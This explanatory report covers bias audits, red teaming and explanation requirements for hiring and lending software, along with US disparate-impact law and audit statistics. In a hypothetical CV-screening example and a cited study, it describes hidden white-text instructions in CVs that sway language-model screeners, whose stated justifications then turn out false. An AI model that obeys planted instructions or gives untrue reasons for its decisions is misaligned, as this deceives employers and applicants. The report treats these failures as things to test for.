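# Bias audits, adversarial testing and interpretability requirements for AI systems that make consequential decisions

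## Consequential decisions and the three ways of checking the systems behind them

Employers, lenders and welfare agencies use software to help make consequential decisions, meaning decisions that give, deny or price something important to a person, such as a job, a loan or a benefit. The software may score job applications, estimate whether a borrower will repay, or flag a benefit claim for investigation. It ranges from a short list of rules to a large language model (LLM), a system that learns to read and write from very large amounts of text.

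Such systems can be checked in three ways. A bias audit statistically compares a system's outcomes or errors between demographic groups. An adversarial test is a deliberate search for inputs or conditions that make a system fail. An interpretability requirement is a rule that a system's workings or its individual decisions must be explainable to a stated audience.

### From an application to a decision

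Suppose Ruth applies to be a warehouse supervisor, and the employer screens CVs with a tool it has bought. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues, 2026) divides such a system into five stages. First, a parser extracts job titles, dates and qualifications from Ruth's CV and the job description. The system then converts both into lists of numbers that it can compare. Next, it computes a score, either by measuring how close the two lists are or by having a language model rate the match. It ranks the applicants by score to produce a shortlist, and human resources staff make the final choice. Early errors carry forward, so if the parser records Ruth's current job as having ended in 2019, every later stage uses the wrong work history.

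Someone has to set a threshold to turn a score into a recommendation. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) describes how this worked at pymetrics, which screened applicants for many employers. Applicants played online games, and a model turned features of their play into a score between 0 and 1. Scores above 0.5 became "recommend" and scores below it "do not recommend", and the employer then decided whom to interview. Applicants who score 0.49 and 0.51 are almost the same by the model's measure, but only the one with 0.51 is likely to hear back.

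The score's meaning depends on how the model was built. The textbook chapter *When is automated decision making legitimate?* describes three ways to automate decisions. Programmers can translate existing rules, such as minimum qualifications, into code. A model can learn to imitate past human judgements, or it can learn from records to predict an outcome, such as repayment of a loan. At pymetrics, the training data consisted of game play from at least fifty current employees in the role and, for comparison, random profiles from the company's database. A high score therefore meant that an applicant played like current employees, which does not necessarily mean they would be good at the job.

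A result like Ruth's usually involves two organisations: a vendor that builds the system and a deployer (an employer, lender or agency) that uses it on people. Some deployers build their own systems. When the roles are separate, neither party sees everything. Sharma and Molamohammadi (2026), in *How Supply Chain Dependencies Complicate Bias Measurement and Accountability Attribution*, note that vendors design the algorithms but have little view of the conditions in which customers use them, while deployers choose and configure a product they cannot inspect. Combining components can also introduce bias. A CV parser that shows no bias by itself may contribute to discrimination once an employer joins it to a particular ranking algorithm and cut-off.

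A single decision can be split among several parties, as it is at Barcelona's public employment agency. According to *Applied and Filtered* (2026), an analyst there searches a platform whose ranking logic the agency cannot see, then sends a shortlist to the hiring employer, who makes the final choice. The agency does not systematically collect data on those choices, so nobody involved would notice if they disadvantaged one group.

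Systems also differ in how much of the decision they leave to people. A system decides when its output takes effect without review, as when it rejects everyone below the threshold. It ranks when it puts people in order for someone else to work through, and it advises when it gives a reviewer a score or recommendation that the reviewer is free to depart from. The format of the output does not show which of these roles the system has. Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026), who tested language models as CV screeners in *Can AI Judge You?*, point out that a yes-or-no recommendation may go to a human reviewer, while a detailed assessment of each qualification may feed an automatic rule. The number of applications matters too. Bommasani and colleagues treat "do not recommend" as equivalent to rejection, even though the employer formally makes the decision, because the positions they studied drew more applications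 than staff could read.

The form of a system's output also affects which differences show up in it. When Roy and colleagues removed three required qualifications from a software engineer's CV, the score one model gave it fell by about twelve points out of 100. The same model shortlisted the weakened CV every time when asked for a yes or a no. Anyone checking such a tool has to test it with the form of output the deployer uses.

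### Why these systems need checking

*When is automated decision making legitimate?* argues that software deserves special attention even though people are also biased and hard to read. Organisations seldom leave hiring or credit decisions to one person, because they know that individual judgement is unreliable. They use written procedures, assigned responsibilities and chances to object. Software that replaces these procedures can remove the protections they provide. For example, an online loan form may give a borrower no way to report an error in her credit file, which she could have pointed out to a loan officer.

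Scale is the most obvious reason for concern. A prejudiced manager does damage in one department, but a faulty model repeats its fault on everyone who applies, sometimes at several employers, since some pymetrics models screened applicants for more than one company. Stewart (2026) notes in *Beyond Explanation* that this repetition has one advantage, because thousands of decisions by the same algorithm form a pattern that an outsider can verify, whereas scattered human decisions do not.

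Some models are opaque because even their designers find them hard to explain. Others are opaque because vendors or deployers choose to disclose less than they could, usually on the ground that disclosure would expose trade secrets or help applicants game the system. In *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, Cofone and Strandburg (2026) argue that the technical difficulty is often overstated, since a company can describe its training data and main design choices even if nobody fully understands the model. They also warn against taking the case for secrecy at face value, because secrecy can hide a decision-maker's errors and self-interest.

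Results can also be hard to contest. Stewart distinguishes knowing why a decision was made from being able to challenge whether it was correct. An applicant who learns that her risk score was 0.73 cannot verify the figure, find out what would have changed it, or cross-examine the software. But an exact score is easier to test than a human impression if someone has access to the system, because they can change one fact, resubmit the application, and see whether the score now crosses a threshold of 0.80.

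### Treatment, impact and proxies

Disparate treatment means treating a person differently because of a protected characteristic, a trait such as race, sex or age that discrimination law restricts as a basis for decisions. A tool that took points off every applicant who ticked "female" would do this.

Disparate impact means that a neutral-looking practice disadvantages a protected group without sufficient justification. A separate legal test determines whether the justification is sufficient. For example, an employer who rejects everyone with a year's gap in their work history may turn away many more women than men, even without asking applicants their sex.

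Deleting the protected characteristic from the data does not solve the problem, because other variables, called proxies, can carry information about it. Weerts, Kelly-Lyth and colleagues (2024), in *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination*, give the example of postal codes in ethnically segregated cities. Fagan (2025), in *Proxy Discrimination After Students for Fair Admissions*, gives the examples of the high school a borrower attended, which may correlate with race, and the amount of paternity leave an employee took, which may correlate with sex. Sometimes the link to a protected characteristic appears only when a model combines several variables.

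Weerts and colleagues distinguish between whether a variable can act as a proxy and whether a model uses it as one. Photographs of faces contain enough information to predict skin colour, but not every program that processes faces uses that information in a way that disadvantages anyone.

It can be hard to establish whether a model uses a proxy. A model might score applicants for a programming job on their degree subject and years of programming experience, and give the subject almost no weight. If applicants who studied software engineering started programming earlier, their subject still affects the score through their years of experience. Whether the model "uses" degree subject as a proxy for sex then depends on whether the investigator changes the subject alone or also lets the years of experience change with it.

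Language models can pick up on even subtler cues. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025) found that models could infer applicants' demographics from details such as college affiliations and become biased as a result, though their written reasoning showed no sign of the bias.

### The question behind each practice

A bias audit measures how outcomes differ between groups. It requires a large number of results and each person's group. The best-known measure, the impact ratio, compares the shares of two groups that receive the favourable outcome. A measured disparity is usually called adverse impact, whether or not the employer can justify it. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) uses "audit" much more broadly, for any systematic evaluation of an AI system against criteria fixed in advance. The Ada Lovelace Institute's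 *Examining the Black Box* (2020) stresses that a bias audit tests one hypothesis about a system's inputs and outputs, so a system with a clean result for gender may still discriminate on other grounds or have other kinds of fault. Comparing groups also cannot establish whether the tool treated Ruth correctly.

Adversarial testing, often called red teaming, is a search for ways a system can fail. Failures can come from deliberate cheating or from ordinary inputs, such as a badly scanned CV or an unusual date format. Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025) argue in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* that testers should examine the whole system, including the people and procedures around the model. One failure proves that the system can fail, but finding none does not prove that it cannot, because other testers or more time might have revealed one.

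In a paired test, the tester submits two applications that differ only in a sign of group membership, such as the applicant's name, and compares the results. The inputs are artificial, as in an adversarial test, but the aim is to detect differences between groups, as in a bias audit.

An interpretability requirement addresses why a system produced a particular result and whether anyone can explain it. The kind of explanation needed depends on who will read it. *SCITUS* (2026), a proposal for adapting American guidance on AI risk to Canada, calls for technical explanations for reviewers, plain language for the people affected and summaries for oversight bodies. If the model is simple, a reader can take the explanation directly from its rules or weights. If it is complicated, the vendor usually supplies a post-hoc explanation, which a separate method produces afterwards. *Interpretability Can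 Be Actionable* (2026) describes understandability as "orthogonal to faithfulness". A printout of a million model weights, for example, would be perfectly faithful but useless as an explanation. An explanation such as "too little warehouse experience" is easy to understand, but the applicant's experience may have had nothing to do with the score.

### One CV-screening tool under three checks

In this hypothetical example, Ruth's employer can buy a screening tool in three versions. The employer requires each version to recommend men and women at similar rates, get through two weeks of adversarial testing without a failure, and provide a true main reason, in plain words, for every rejected applicant.

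The vendor's most expensive version gives the whole CV to a language model. Over a year, the model recommends 30% of men and 30% of women, so it passes the bias audit. Then a tester hides an instruction to recommend the candidate in white text at the bottom of a weak CV, and the model follows it. When Ruth asks why she scored 41, the vendor has the model write a paragraph explaining the score. When asked again, the model gives a different explanation, and nobody can tell whether either is true.

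Another version ignores free text and uses only dates, job codes and certificates that the vendor has confirmed with the issuer. It combines them through a thousand small decision trees trained on the employer's past hiring. The testers try hidden instructions, false certificates, odd dates and duplicate applications, and all of these attacks fail. But the tool recommends 30 of every 100 men and only 15 of every 100 women. Past managers avoided people with career gaps, and the model learned to do the same, with gaps serving as a proxy for sex. Ruth also gets no usable reason for her result, because two post-hoc methods attribute it to different causes.

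The cheapest version is a points scheme. It awards ten points for each year of unbroken warehouse work and twenty if the words "forklift certificate" appear in the CV, and it recommends anyone who reaches fifty. Ruth can work out her score by hand and see where she fell short. But anyone who has taken time out to raise children starts again from zero, and far fewer women than men reach fifty. The testers need about five minutes to find that an applicant who writes "I have never held a forklift certificate" gets the twenty points.

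Real systems can also do well on one check and badly on another. Roy and colleagues ran a paired test with Indian surnames on four language models and found no statistically significant overall effect on scores or shortlisting. Yet instructions hidden in a CV could often sway three of the four models when they were unprotected. When manipulation reversed a decision, the stated justification was also wrong. This resembles the invented language-model example, though an average can hide large differences for particular names and jobs, and the researchers found some.

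Explanations can mislead in the opposite direction. *Explainability for fair machine learning* (2020) describes a model that researchers had retrained so that a standard explanation method showed no reliance on sex. A reviewer who read only that explanation would have approved the model, but it made nearly all the same predictions as before. The gap between men and women barely changed because the model relied on proxies for sex instead.

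Fixing one fault can make another worse. *Fairness Increases Adversarial Vulnerability* (2022) found that training models to treat groups more equally could make them easier to fool. The experiments involved image recognition, so the result may not apply to tools that screen CVs. Still, a vendor that retrains its tool after a bad bias audit has good reason to repeat the adversarial tests.

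## Disparate impact and where the law still recognises it

An employer's screening tool can recommend men at twice the rate of women without the employer breaking the law. In the United States, a measured disparity counts as disparate impact only after a three-step test. Congress added the test in 1991 to Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the main federal law against discrimination at work.

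The person suing must first show that a particular practice causes a disparity by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. The employer then has to show that the practice is "job related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity". If the employer does so, the claim can still succeed if the employer refuses to adopt a less discriminatory alternative, meaning a practice that serves the same purpose about as well with a smaller disparity.

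One version of Ruth's screening tool had learned to mark down career gaps. The women it turned away could show the disparity from its recommendation rates and trace it to the tool. The employer would then need evidence that people with unbroken work histories make better warehouse supervisors. Even then, the employer could lose if the women showed that total years of experience predicted performance about as well and left a smaller gap between the sexes.

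### From Griggs to the Civil Rights Act of 1991

The disparate impact test goes back to Griggs v. Duke Power Co. (1971). Duke Power, a North Carolina power company, required a high school education or a pass in a general intelligence test for its better jobs. According to the 1960 census, 34% of white men in the state had finished high school, against 12% of Black men, and the company could not show that either requirement had much to do with performing the work. The lower courts found no intention to discriminate, but the Supreme Court held that the requirements were still unlawful because Congress had aimed Title VII at the consequences of employment practices and not only at motives.

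In 1978 four federal agencies turned this into instructions for employers by issuing the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures. Under the Guidelines, a selection procedure with an adverse impact is discriminatory unless the employer has validated it, which usually means showing with data that it predicts or represents performance in the job. The Guidelines are also the source of the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb that an impact ratio below 0.8 calls for scrutiny.

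The Supreme Court made disparate impact claims harder to win in Wards Cove Packing Co. v. Atonio (1989), which concerned Alaskan salmon canneries where most cannery workers were nonwhite and most of the better-paid staff were white. The Court held that comparing the two workforces did not prove disparate impact. Workers had to identify the specific practice responsible and persuade the court that the employer's justification failed. The Civil Rights Act of 1991 kept the requirement to identify a practice but made employers prove their justification. It also allowed an exception that could matter for AI tools. If a plaintiff shows that the elements of a decision process cannot be separated for analysis, the court may treat the whole process as one practice.

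### What a bias audit contributes to a claim

A bias audit is relevant only to the first of these steps. It can show that outcomes differ between groups and, if it compares the pool of people before and after screening, that the difference arises when the tool screens them. It does not show whether the tool predicts good work or whether a better tool exists, so an employer with a bad audit result may still have a complete defence.

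Equal selection rates at the end of a hiring or promotion process are not a complete defence to a disparate impact claim. In Connecticut v. Teal (1982), about 54% of Black candidates and 80% of white candidates passed a written test for promotion to supervisor. The state then promoted a larger share of its Black candidates than of its white ones and argued that this made up for the difference in pass rates. The Supreme Court rejected the argument by five votes to four, because Title VII protects individuals, and the Black candidates who had failed the test gained nothing from the promotion of others. The same reasoning applies to an employer whose software screens out a disproportionate share of women at the CV stage, even if its managers even out the final hiring rates at interview.

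Equal selection rates do not rebut a claim of disparate treatment. Suppose the vendor lowered the pass mark for women until the tool recommended 30% of each sex. The audit would find no disparity, but the 1991 Act forbids employers to use different cut-off scores by race or sex in employment tests.

### The federal retreat

In April 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which made it federal policy "to eliminate the use of disparate-impact liability in all contexts" as far as possible. An executive order can direct federal agencies but cannot repeal a statute, so the order's effect has depended on how much each agency could change by itself.

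The clearest change was in lending. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) forbids creditors to discriminate based on race, sex, age and several other characteristics. Since 1977 its implementing rules, Regulation B, had included an "effects test" modelled on Griggs. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which now writes those rules, removed the test in *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), published on 22 April and in force since 21 July. The CFPB states in the new text that the Act does not provide for the effects test.

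The CFPB relies mainly on ECOA's wording. The Supreme Court held in 2015 that an anti-discrimination law covers disparate impact when its text refers to the consequences of actions and not just to the mindset of those taking them. Title VII does this by prohibiting practices that "deprive or tend to deprive" people of opportunities, but the CFPB finds no similar language in ECOA. The best evidence against its reading is a 1976 Senate committee report that named Griggs as a guide for courts applying the Act. The CFPB acknowledges the report but gives it little weight against the text. It also argues that fear of liability may lead lenders to consider race or sex when writing their policies, or deter them from using cheaper and newer methods. Most of the roughly 64,500 comments on the proposal opposed it, and many opponents argued that the effects test was especially useful against discrimination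 by complex AI systems.

The rule still prohibits neutral-looking criteria that act as proxies if a lender designed or applied them intending to advantage or disadvantage a protected group. This exception fits a lender that picks postal codes to avoid Black borrowers. It fits poorly where the proxy comes from training a model on past repayment data, since nobody chose it for that purpose. A lender that keeps the model after an audit reveals the problem may still fall outside the exception, because US courts have usually distinguished knowing about an effect from intending it.

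Two lawsuits challenge the rule. The National Fair Housing Alliance (NFHA) sued in Washington on 27 May 2026 with Rise Economy, a community-investment group, and BLDS and SolasAI, two firms that analyse lending models for bias. In the complaint, NFHA (2026) argues that the rule contradicts the position that Congress, the agencies and the courts have consistently held for fifty years. According to the legal blog Consumer Finance Monitor, the plaintiffs did not ask the judge to suspend the rule during the case. Written arguments are due to continue until 12 January 2027. The blog expects the case to reach the Supreme Court and says the CFPB may well win there. The National Urban League and an association of Massachusetts community developers filed the other suit in Boston on 29 October (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*). The new rule applies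 to lenders unless a court sets it aside.

People who claim welfare benefits already had less protection against disparate impact. Title VI of the Civil Rights Act covers programmes that receive federal money, but Alexander v. Sandoval (2001) stopped private individuals from suing under its disparate-impact regulations, so they could only ask a federal department to act. In December 2025 the Justice Department removed disparate impact from its own Title VI regulations.

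### The Justice Department's argument against the EEOC's guidelines

Employment was harder to change, because Congress had written the three-step test into the statute. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the agency that enforces Title VII, asked the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel whether the disparate-impact provisions were constitutional as the EEOC interpreted them. The Office, which gives legal advice to the rest of the executive branch, answered on 9 June 2026 that they were not. The reasoning in the Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026) runs as follows:

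1. The Constitution guarantees equal treatment by government, not equal outcomes.
2. The government may not push private employers into racial discrimination that it could not carry out itself.
3. Almost every job requirement has a worse effect on some protected group, so an employer who is liable for effects alone is always exposed.
4. Such an employer can protect itself most easily by adjusting its practices until the numbers even out. This is a decision based on race, even if the new practice looks neutral.
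5. Liability for effects alone therefore pressures employers to discriminate, and is unconstitutional unless courts confine it.

The Office's main example for the fourth premise is Ricci v. DeStefano (2009). New Haven gave a promotion exam in its fire department, and white candidates did better than others. The city feared a disparate-impact claim and threw out the results, so the successful candidates did not get their promotions.

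The Office proposes to save the statute from invalidity by treating a disparity as a way to detect probable intentional discrimination, much as the Supreme Court had recently done with voting rights in Louisiana v. Callais (2026). This reading would change each step of the test.

| Step | Title VII as amended in 1991 | The Office's reading |
|---|---|---|
| Disparity | The plaintiff shows that a particular practice causes it | The plaintiff must also set out specific facts about the cause when first filing the claim |
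| Justification | The employer shows that the practice is job related and consistent with business necessity | Common requirements are presumed to be job related, and only those with no plausible link to the job fail |
| Alternative | The plaintiff shows that the employer refuses a less discriminatory alternative | The alternative must be equally effective, including on cost, and the employer wins if this is reasonably debatable |

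The change to the justification would decide most cases. The Office presumes that requirements such as aptitude tests and high school graduation are job related, and Duke Power lost in 1971 over the same kinds of requirement. The employer with the career-gap tool would no longer need data on supervisors' performance. It could say that an unbroken work history suggests reliability, and the disparate impact claim would probably fail.

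The Office also found the validation rules in the Uniform Guidelines unlawful. The rules list 34 "essential" items of documentation for one type of validation study, 19 for another and 25 for a third. The Office believes this pushes employers towards adjusting their numbers instead of doing the studies.

### Replies to the opinion

On 1 July a group of former EEOC leaders, including the former chairs Charlotte Burrows and Jenny Yang, published a rebuttal, which the law firm Husch Blackwell summarises in *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance* (2026). The group argues that Title VII has prohibited more than intentional discrimination since 1964, that the voting-rights case arose from deliberate racial redistricting and has little bearing on hiring, and that the presumption of job-relatedness contradicts the statute. It also says the Office offers no evidence that employers respond to the law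 by making race-based decisions.

This last objection concerns the premise the argument depends on most. The three-step test does not require equal numbers, and an employer can keep a well-founded selection test whatever the disparity. Ricci is also an awkward example, because New Haven lost. The Supreme Court held that an employer may not discard test results because of race without a strong basis in evidence that keeping them would make it liable. The Office replies that the case still shows which way the law pushes employers, since New Haven discarded its results without facing any real liability. That is a reasonable inference about one city, but it does not show how employers in general behave. Some may adjust their numbers, while others may drop a requirement they never needed.

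The Office would also object to the second response if the employer's purpose was to change the racial balance of its staff. This is hard to reconcile with its own reading of the third step, under which an employer who refuses an equally good alternative with a smaller disparity invites an inference of discrimination. An employer who adopts the alternative because of the smaller disparity might then be accused of discriminating against the other group. The majority in Ricci was more permissive, saying that Title VII allows an employer to consider, before using a test, how to design it so that people of every race have a fair opportunity. On that view, a vendor that retrains a biased model before deployment takes less legal risk than an employer that overturns the model's results afterwards.

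The 1991 Act also weighs against the Office's reading. Its stated purposes include codifying "business necessity" as the Supreme Court had explained it in Griggs and other decisions before Wards Cove. It ties the meaning of an alternative practice to the law as it stood on 4 June 1989, the day before Wards Cove. The Office nevertheless relies on Wards Cove for the requirement that an alternative be equally effective. That wording also appears in a 1988 opinion, but only four justices joined the relevant part.

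The former officials are also concerned about AI. *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* (Burrows, 2026), written by the former chair, argues that the basic legal question for any screening device is whether it measures what the job requires. An employer that buys a tool nobody can explain has particular reason to ask this, but under the Office's reading it would have little legal incentive to find out.

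### Employment claims after the opinion

The opinion guides federal agencies but does not bind courts, so Title VII and the Supreme Court's decisions on it still apply. The EEOC rescinded its guidance on voluntary affirmative action on 30 June. *EEOC votes to rescind Obama-era conviction and arrest record guidance* (Colvin, 2026) reports that in October the agency also voted to rescind its 2012 guidance on applicants with criminal records. The Uniform Guidelines may be next, since Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that a proposal to rescind the agency's decades-old hiring guidelines has gone to the White House for review. Sending the proposal for review does not repeal the guidelines, and even final repeal would leave the three-step test in the statute.

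Rejected applicants can still sue, as Husch Blackwell stresses in its advice to employers. But a private claim is a weaker check than an agency investigation, because an applicant usually does not know how the tool treated anyone else, and she has to make a plausible claim before a court will order the employer to hand over its data.

The leading private case on AI hiring tools is Mobley v. Workday. Derek Mobley, who is Black, over 40 and disabled, sued the software company Workday in 2023. He alleges that its screening tools kept him from more than 100 jobs before employers had considered him (Hale, 2026, *Workday accused of AI bias in job screening, faces California lawsuit*). Although Workday was a vendor and not the prospective employer, the judge allowed the case to continue in 2024 on the theory that it had acted as the employers' agent. In 2025 she provisionally allowed other applicants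 over 40 to join the age claim.

In June 2026 Workday argued that California's civil rights law did not apply to the dispute. The judge called this "odd" for a company based in California, as Law360's *Workday Position In AI Bias Suit May Boomerang, Judge Says* reports. The same month she refused to dismiss claims against the company, according to *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice* (Sellers, 2026). These rulings concern whether the claims can proceed, not whether Workday's tools discriminate.

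The age claim is partly protected from the federal retreat because it rests on the Age Discrimination in Employment Act, a separate statute that the Office of Legal Counsel expressly left out of its opinion. Employers have an easier defence under that Act, since they need only show that they relied on a reasonable factor other than age. Two federal appeals courts have also held that the Act's disparate-impact provision protects employees but not job applicants, though their decisions do not bind the court in California.

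### Housing, state law and Europe

Some borrowers also keep a federal claim. The Supreme Court held in Texas Department of Housing and Community Affairs v. Inclusive Communities Project (2015) that the Fair Housing Act, which applies to home loans, covers disparate impact. A mortgage applicant can therefore still challenge a scoring model for its effects, while someone refused a credit card by a similar model can no longer rely on Regulation B. Under the Court's ruling, the plaintiff must show that the lender's policy caused a statistical disparity, not only that the disparity exists.

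States have their own discrimination laws, which federal agencies cannot rewrite. California's employment regulations have expressly covered automated decision systems since October 2025. Under these rules, an employer's anti-bias testing, or its failure to test, is relevant evidence in a discrimination case, so a bias audit can help an employer's defence but does not settle the claim. In September 2026, fourteen state attorneys general issued guidance saying they would continue to enforce civil rights protections in employment, lending and housing (Smith, 2026, *NFHA Commends State Attorneys General for Affirming Key Antidiscrimination Protections*).

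New Jersey adopted broad disparate-impact rules in late 2025, which the Mortgage Bankers Association is now challenging in court. Its lawyers call them "the most expansive and aggressive disparate-impact regime in the nation" (Lee, 2026, *MBA files lawsuit to halt New Jersey's disparate-impact rules*). The association argues that the rules force lenders into race-conscious choices that federal law prohibits (Romero, 2026, *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*). This is close to the Office of Legal Counsel's argument about Title VII, and if it succeeds in court, state laws will be vulnerable too.

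The European equivalent of disparate impact is indirect discrimination. Under EU equality directives, it occurs when an apparently neutral provision, criterion or practice puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage, unless it serves a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means. Britain's Equality Act 2010 has a similar test and requires the means to be proportionate. Courts consider alternatives as part of the justification, so the applicant does not have to prove a separate third step. If ignoring career gaps would serve the employer's purpose equally well, the employer will struggle to show that penalising them is necessary. The British Act also covers lenders and public bodies. Outside employment, the EU directives cover race and sex but not age, disability or religion, although many member states go further.

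British law also makes it easier to bring a claim when nobody can explain a disparity. In Essop v Home Office (2017), civil servants had to pass a skills assessment to be promoted. Ethnic minority candidates passed at about 40% of the rate of white candidates, and nobody knew why. The UK Supreme Court held that the claimants had to show that the assessment put their group at a disadvantage and that they had suffered that disadvantage themselves, but did not have to explain the reason for it. The employer could then try to justify the assessment. Applicants rejected by an opaque model could use the same reasoning if they can obtain the pass rates.

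## How a bias audit is calculated

A bias audit uses pass rates like those in Essop. The auditor defines the decision, collects each person's outcome and group, calculates each group's selection rate, compares the rates, tests whether chance could explain the gap, and reports the figures. The arithmetic takes a few minutes, but the choices that come before it require more judgement, and auditors who choose differently can get different results for the same tool.

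### Choosing what to count

Suppose a tool like the one that screened Ruth assessed 250 applicants for supervisor jobs last year. The auditor has to decide what counts as a favourable outcome, such as a recommendation from the tool, an interview or a job offer. Each would give different rates because managers make their own decisions along the way.

*A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (Lam, Davidovic and colleagues, 2024) sets out the criteria that the audit firm BABL AI uses. The company under audit must justify its choice of favourable outcome and any cut-off score. It must also disclose which settings customers can change and whether those settings affect the outcome. If the vendor tests its tool with a cut-off of 50 but the employer uses a cut-off of 70, the audit does not cover the tool as the employer uses it.

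Auditors at the firm BNH.AI described other open choices in a 2023 article for IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. When the same tool screens a candidate for dozens of jobs at one company, counting every application gives that candidate extra weight, but removing the repeats by hand can look like cherry-picking. Some tools sort people into three or more classes, so the auditor has to decide whether a middle class such as "possible" counts as selection.

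Group labels usually come from the applicants, and many decline to give them. The BNH.AI auditors found that employers often hold labels for more of the people they interviewed or hired than of the people they rejected. This imbalance can hide a disparity. Suppose a tool recommends 60 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, so the women's rate is two-thirds of the men's. The employer knows the sex of everyone the tool recommended but of only one in five of the rest. The auditor then sees recommendations for 60 of 68 men and 40 of 52 women, and the women's rate appears to be 87% of the men's.

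### From selection rates to an impact ratio

A group's selection rate is the number of its members who receive the favourable outcome divided by the number who applied. The impact ratio compares that rate with the highest rate of any group:

$$\text{impact ratio} = \frac{\text{selection rate of the group}}{\text{selection rate of the most selected group}}$$

Of the 250 applicants for supervisor jobs, 200 were men and 50 were women. The tool recommended 120 of the men (60%) and 23 of the women (46%). The women's impact ratio is 0.46 ÷ 0.60, or about 0.77, which is low enough to call for scrutiny under the four-fifths rule. But if the tool had recommended one more woman, the women's rate would have been 48% and their ratio exactly 0.80.

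### Testing whether the gap could be chance

A result that depends on one person may be an accident of who happened to apply that year, even if the tool itself always gives the same CV the same score. The two-proportion z-test measures how surprising the gap would be if the tool selected both groups at the same underlying rate:

$$z = \frac{p_1 - p_2}{\sqrt{p(1-p)\left(\frac{1}{n_1}+\frac{1}{n_2}\right)}}$$

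Here p₁ and p₂ are the two selection rates, n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of applicants in the two groups, and p is the selection rate for both groups combined. The denominator is the standard error, the typical size of a gap that chance alone would produce.

In the example, the tool recommended 143 of 250 people, so p is 0.572 and the standard error is about 0.078. The gap is 0.14, which makes z about 1.79. By convention, a gap is statistically significant when z is at least 1.96, because chance alone would produce a gap that large in either direction only about 5% of the time. Chance would produce a gap as large as this one about 7% of the time, so the result is not significant.

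Bommasani and colleagues counted adverse impact in the pymetrics data only where the impact ratio was below 0.8 and z was at least 1.96. By that standard, the supervisor tool shows no adverse impact, but it would with ten times as many applicants and the same selection rates. A gap can also pass the four-fifths rule and still be far too large to explain by chance, as the last row of this table shows.

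| Applicants in each group | Selection rates | Impact ratio | z |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 and 50 | 60% and 46% | 0.77 | 1.79 |
| 2,000 and 500 | 60% and 46% | 0.77 | 5.66 |
| 10,000 and 10,000 | 60% and 54% | 0.90 | 8.57 |

A high z is evidence that a gap exists, but it does not establish that the true ratio is below 0.8. A confidence interval is more informative because it gives a range of values compatible with the data. For the original 250 applicants, the 95% interval for the impact ratio runs from about 0.56 to 1.06, so the data fit both a severe disparity and none. With 2,500 applicants, it runs from 0.69 to 0.85, so a disparity almost certainly exists, but the tool might still satisfy the four-fifths rule in the long run.

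Lam and colleagues require companies to report this kind of uncertainty with each ratio. The z-test's approximation becomes unreliable for samples of fewer than 30 people, so for those they use Fisher's exact test, which calculates the probabilities directly.

### What a small audit can miss

Statistical power is the probability that a test will detect a gap of a given size if the gap exists. Auditors often aim for 80%, meaning that the test would find the gap four times in five. The number of people needed in each group is then roughly:

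$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,[\,p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

The 1.96 sets the significance level and the 0.84 sets the power. If a tool's true selection rates are 50% and 40%, the auditor needs about 385 people in each group. With only 50 in each, the auditor would detect the gap about one time in six. Halving the gap roughly quadruples the number of people needed, so detecting 50% against 45% requires about 1,560 per group.

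The size of the smaller group limits the statistical power of a comparison. If the supervisor tool had assessed 5,000 men instead of 200, with 50 women and the same selection rates, z would rise only from 1.79 to about 2.0. An audit of an employer with few applicants from a minority group may therefore find no significant disparity only because the group was too small to detect one. If the report omits the group sizes, readers cannot tell whether this explains a non-significant result.

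Testing many groups creates the opposite problem, false alarms. Even if a tool treats everyone alike, each test has about a one-in-twenty chance of producing one, so an auditor who runs twenty independent tests should expect about one false alarm. Bommasani and colleagues ran hundreds of tests and applied a correction that limits the expected share of false alarms among the flagged results. The correction reduced the share of positions showing adverse impact against Hispanic applicants from 6.1% to 0.8%.

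The impact ratio has a similar weakness, because the highest selection rate is often partly due to chance. When a very small group happens to have the highest rate, every other group's ratio falls.

### Why the line is at 0.8

The 0.8 figure comes from hiring guidelines that California issued in 1972 and has no special statistical basis. Some of the drafters wanted a statistical test, but enforcement staff could not realistically run one. The drafters chose 80% as a compromise between colleagues who favoured 70% and those who favoured 90%. Federal agencies adopted the same figure in the Uniform Guidelines in 1978.

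The official questions and answers, *Uniform Employee Selection Guidelines*, describe the four-fifths rule as a practical way to keep the agencies' attention on serious discrepancies, not as a legal definition of discrimination. The rule is useful because anyone with a calculator can apply it and it measures the gap in selection rates regardless of the employer's size. If statistical significance were the only standard, a company with 50,000 male and 50,000 female applicants would fail for selecting 50% of one sex and 49% of the other, but a small firm could pass after selecting seven of ten men and three of ten women.

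The main drawback of a fixed ratio is that it can miss serious gaps. The version of the rule in the Department of Labor's regulations therefore lets a smaller gap count as adverse impact if it is both statistically and practically significant. Under the same regulations, a larger gap may not count if it is based on small numbers.

The agencies give the example of an employer that rejects people with arrest records, which disqualifies 10% of Hispanic applicants and 4% of other white applicants. Their selection rates are 90% and 96%, so the impact ratio is 0.94, well above the threshold. Yet Hispanic applicants are two and a half times as likely to be rejected, and the agencies said they would treat this as adverse impact. When very few people are selected, the ratio instead makes small differences look large. A tool that recommends 2% of men and 1.5% of women has an impact ratio of 0.75, although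 recommending one more woman in every 200 would close the gap.

### New York City's specification

New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, bars employers from using an automated hiring or promotion tool unless an independent auditor has audited it for bias within the past year. The *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023), from the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, sets out the formulas the audit must use.

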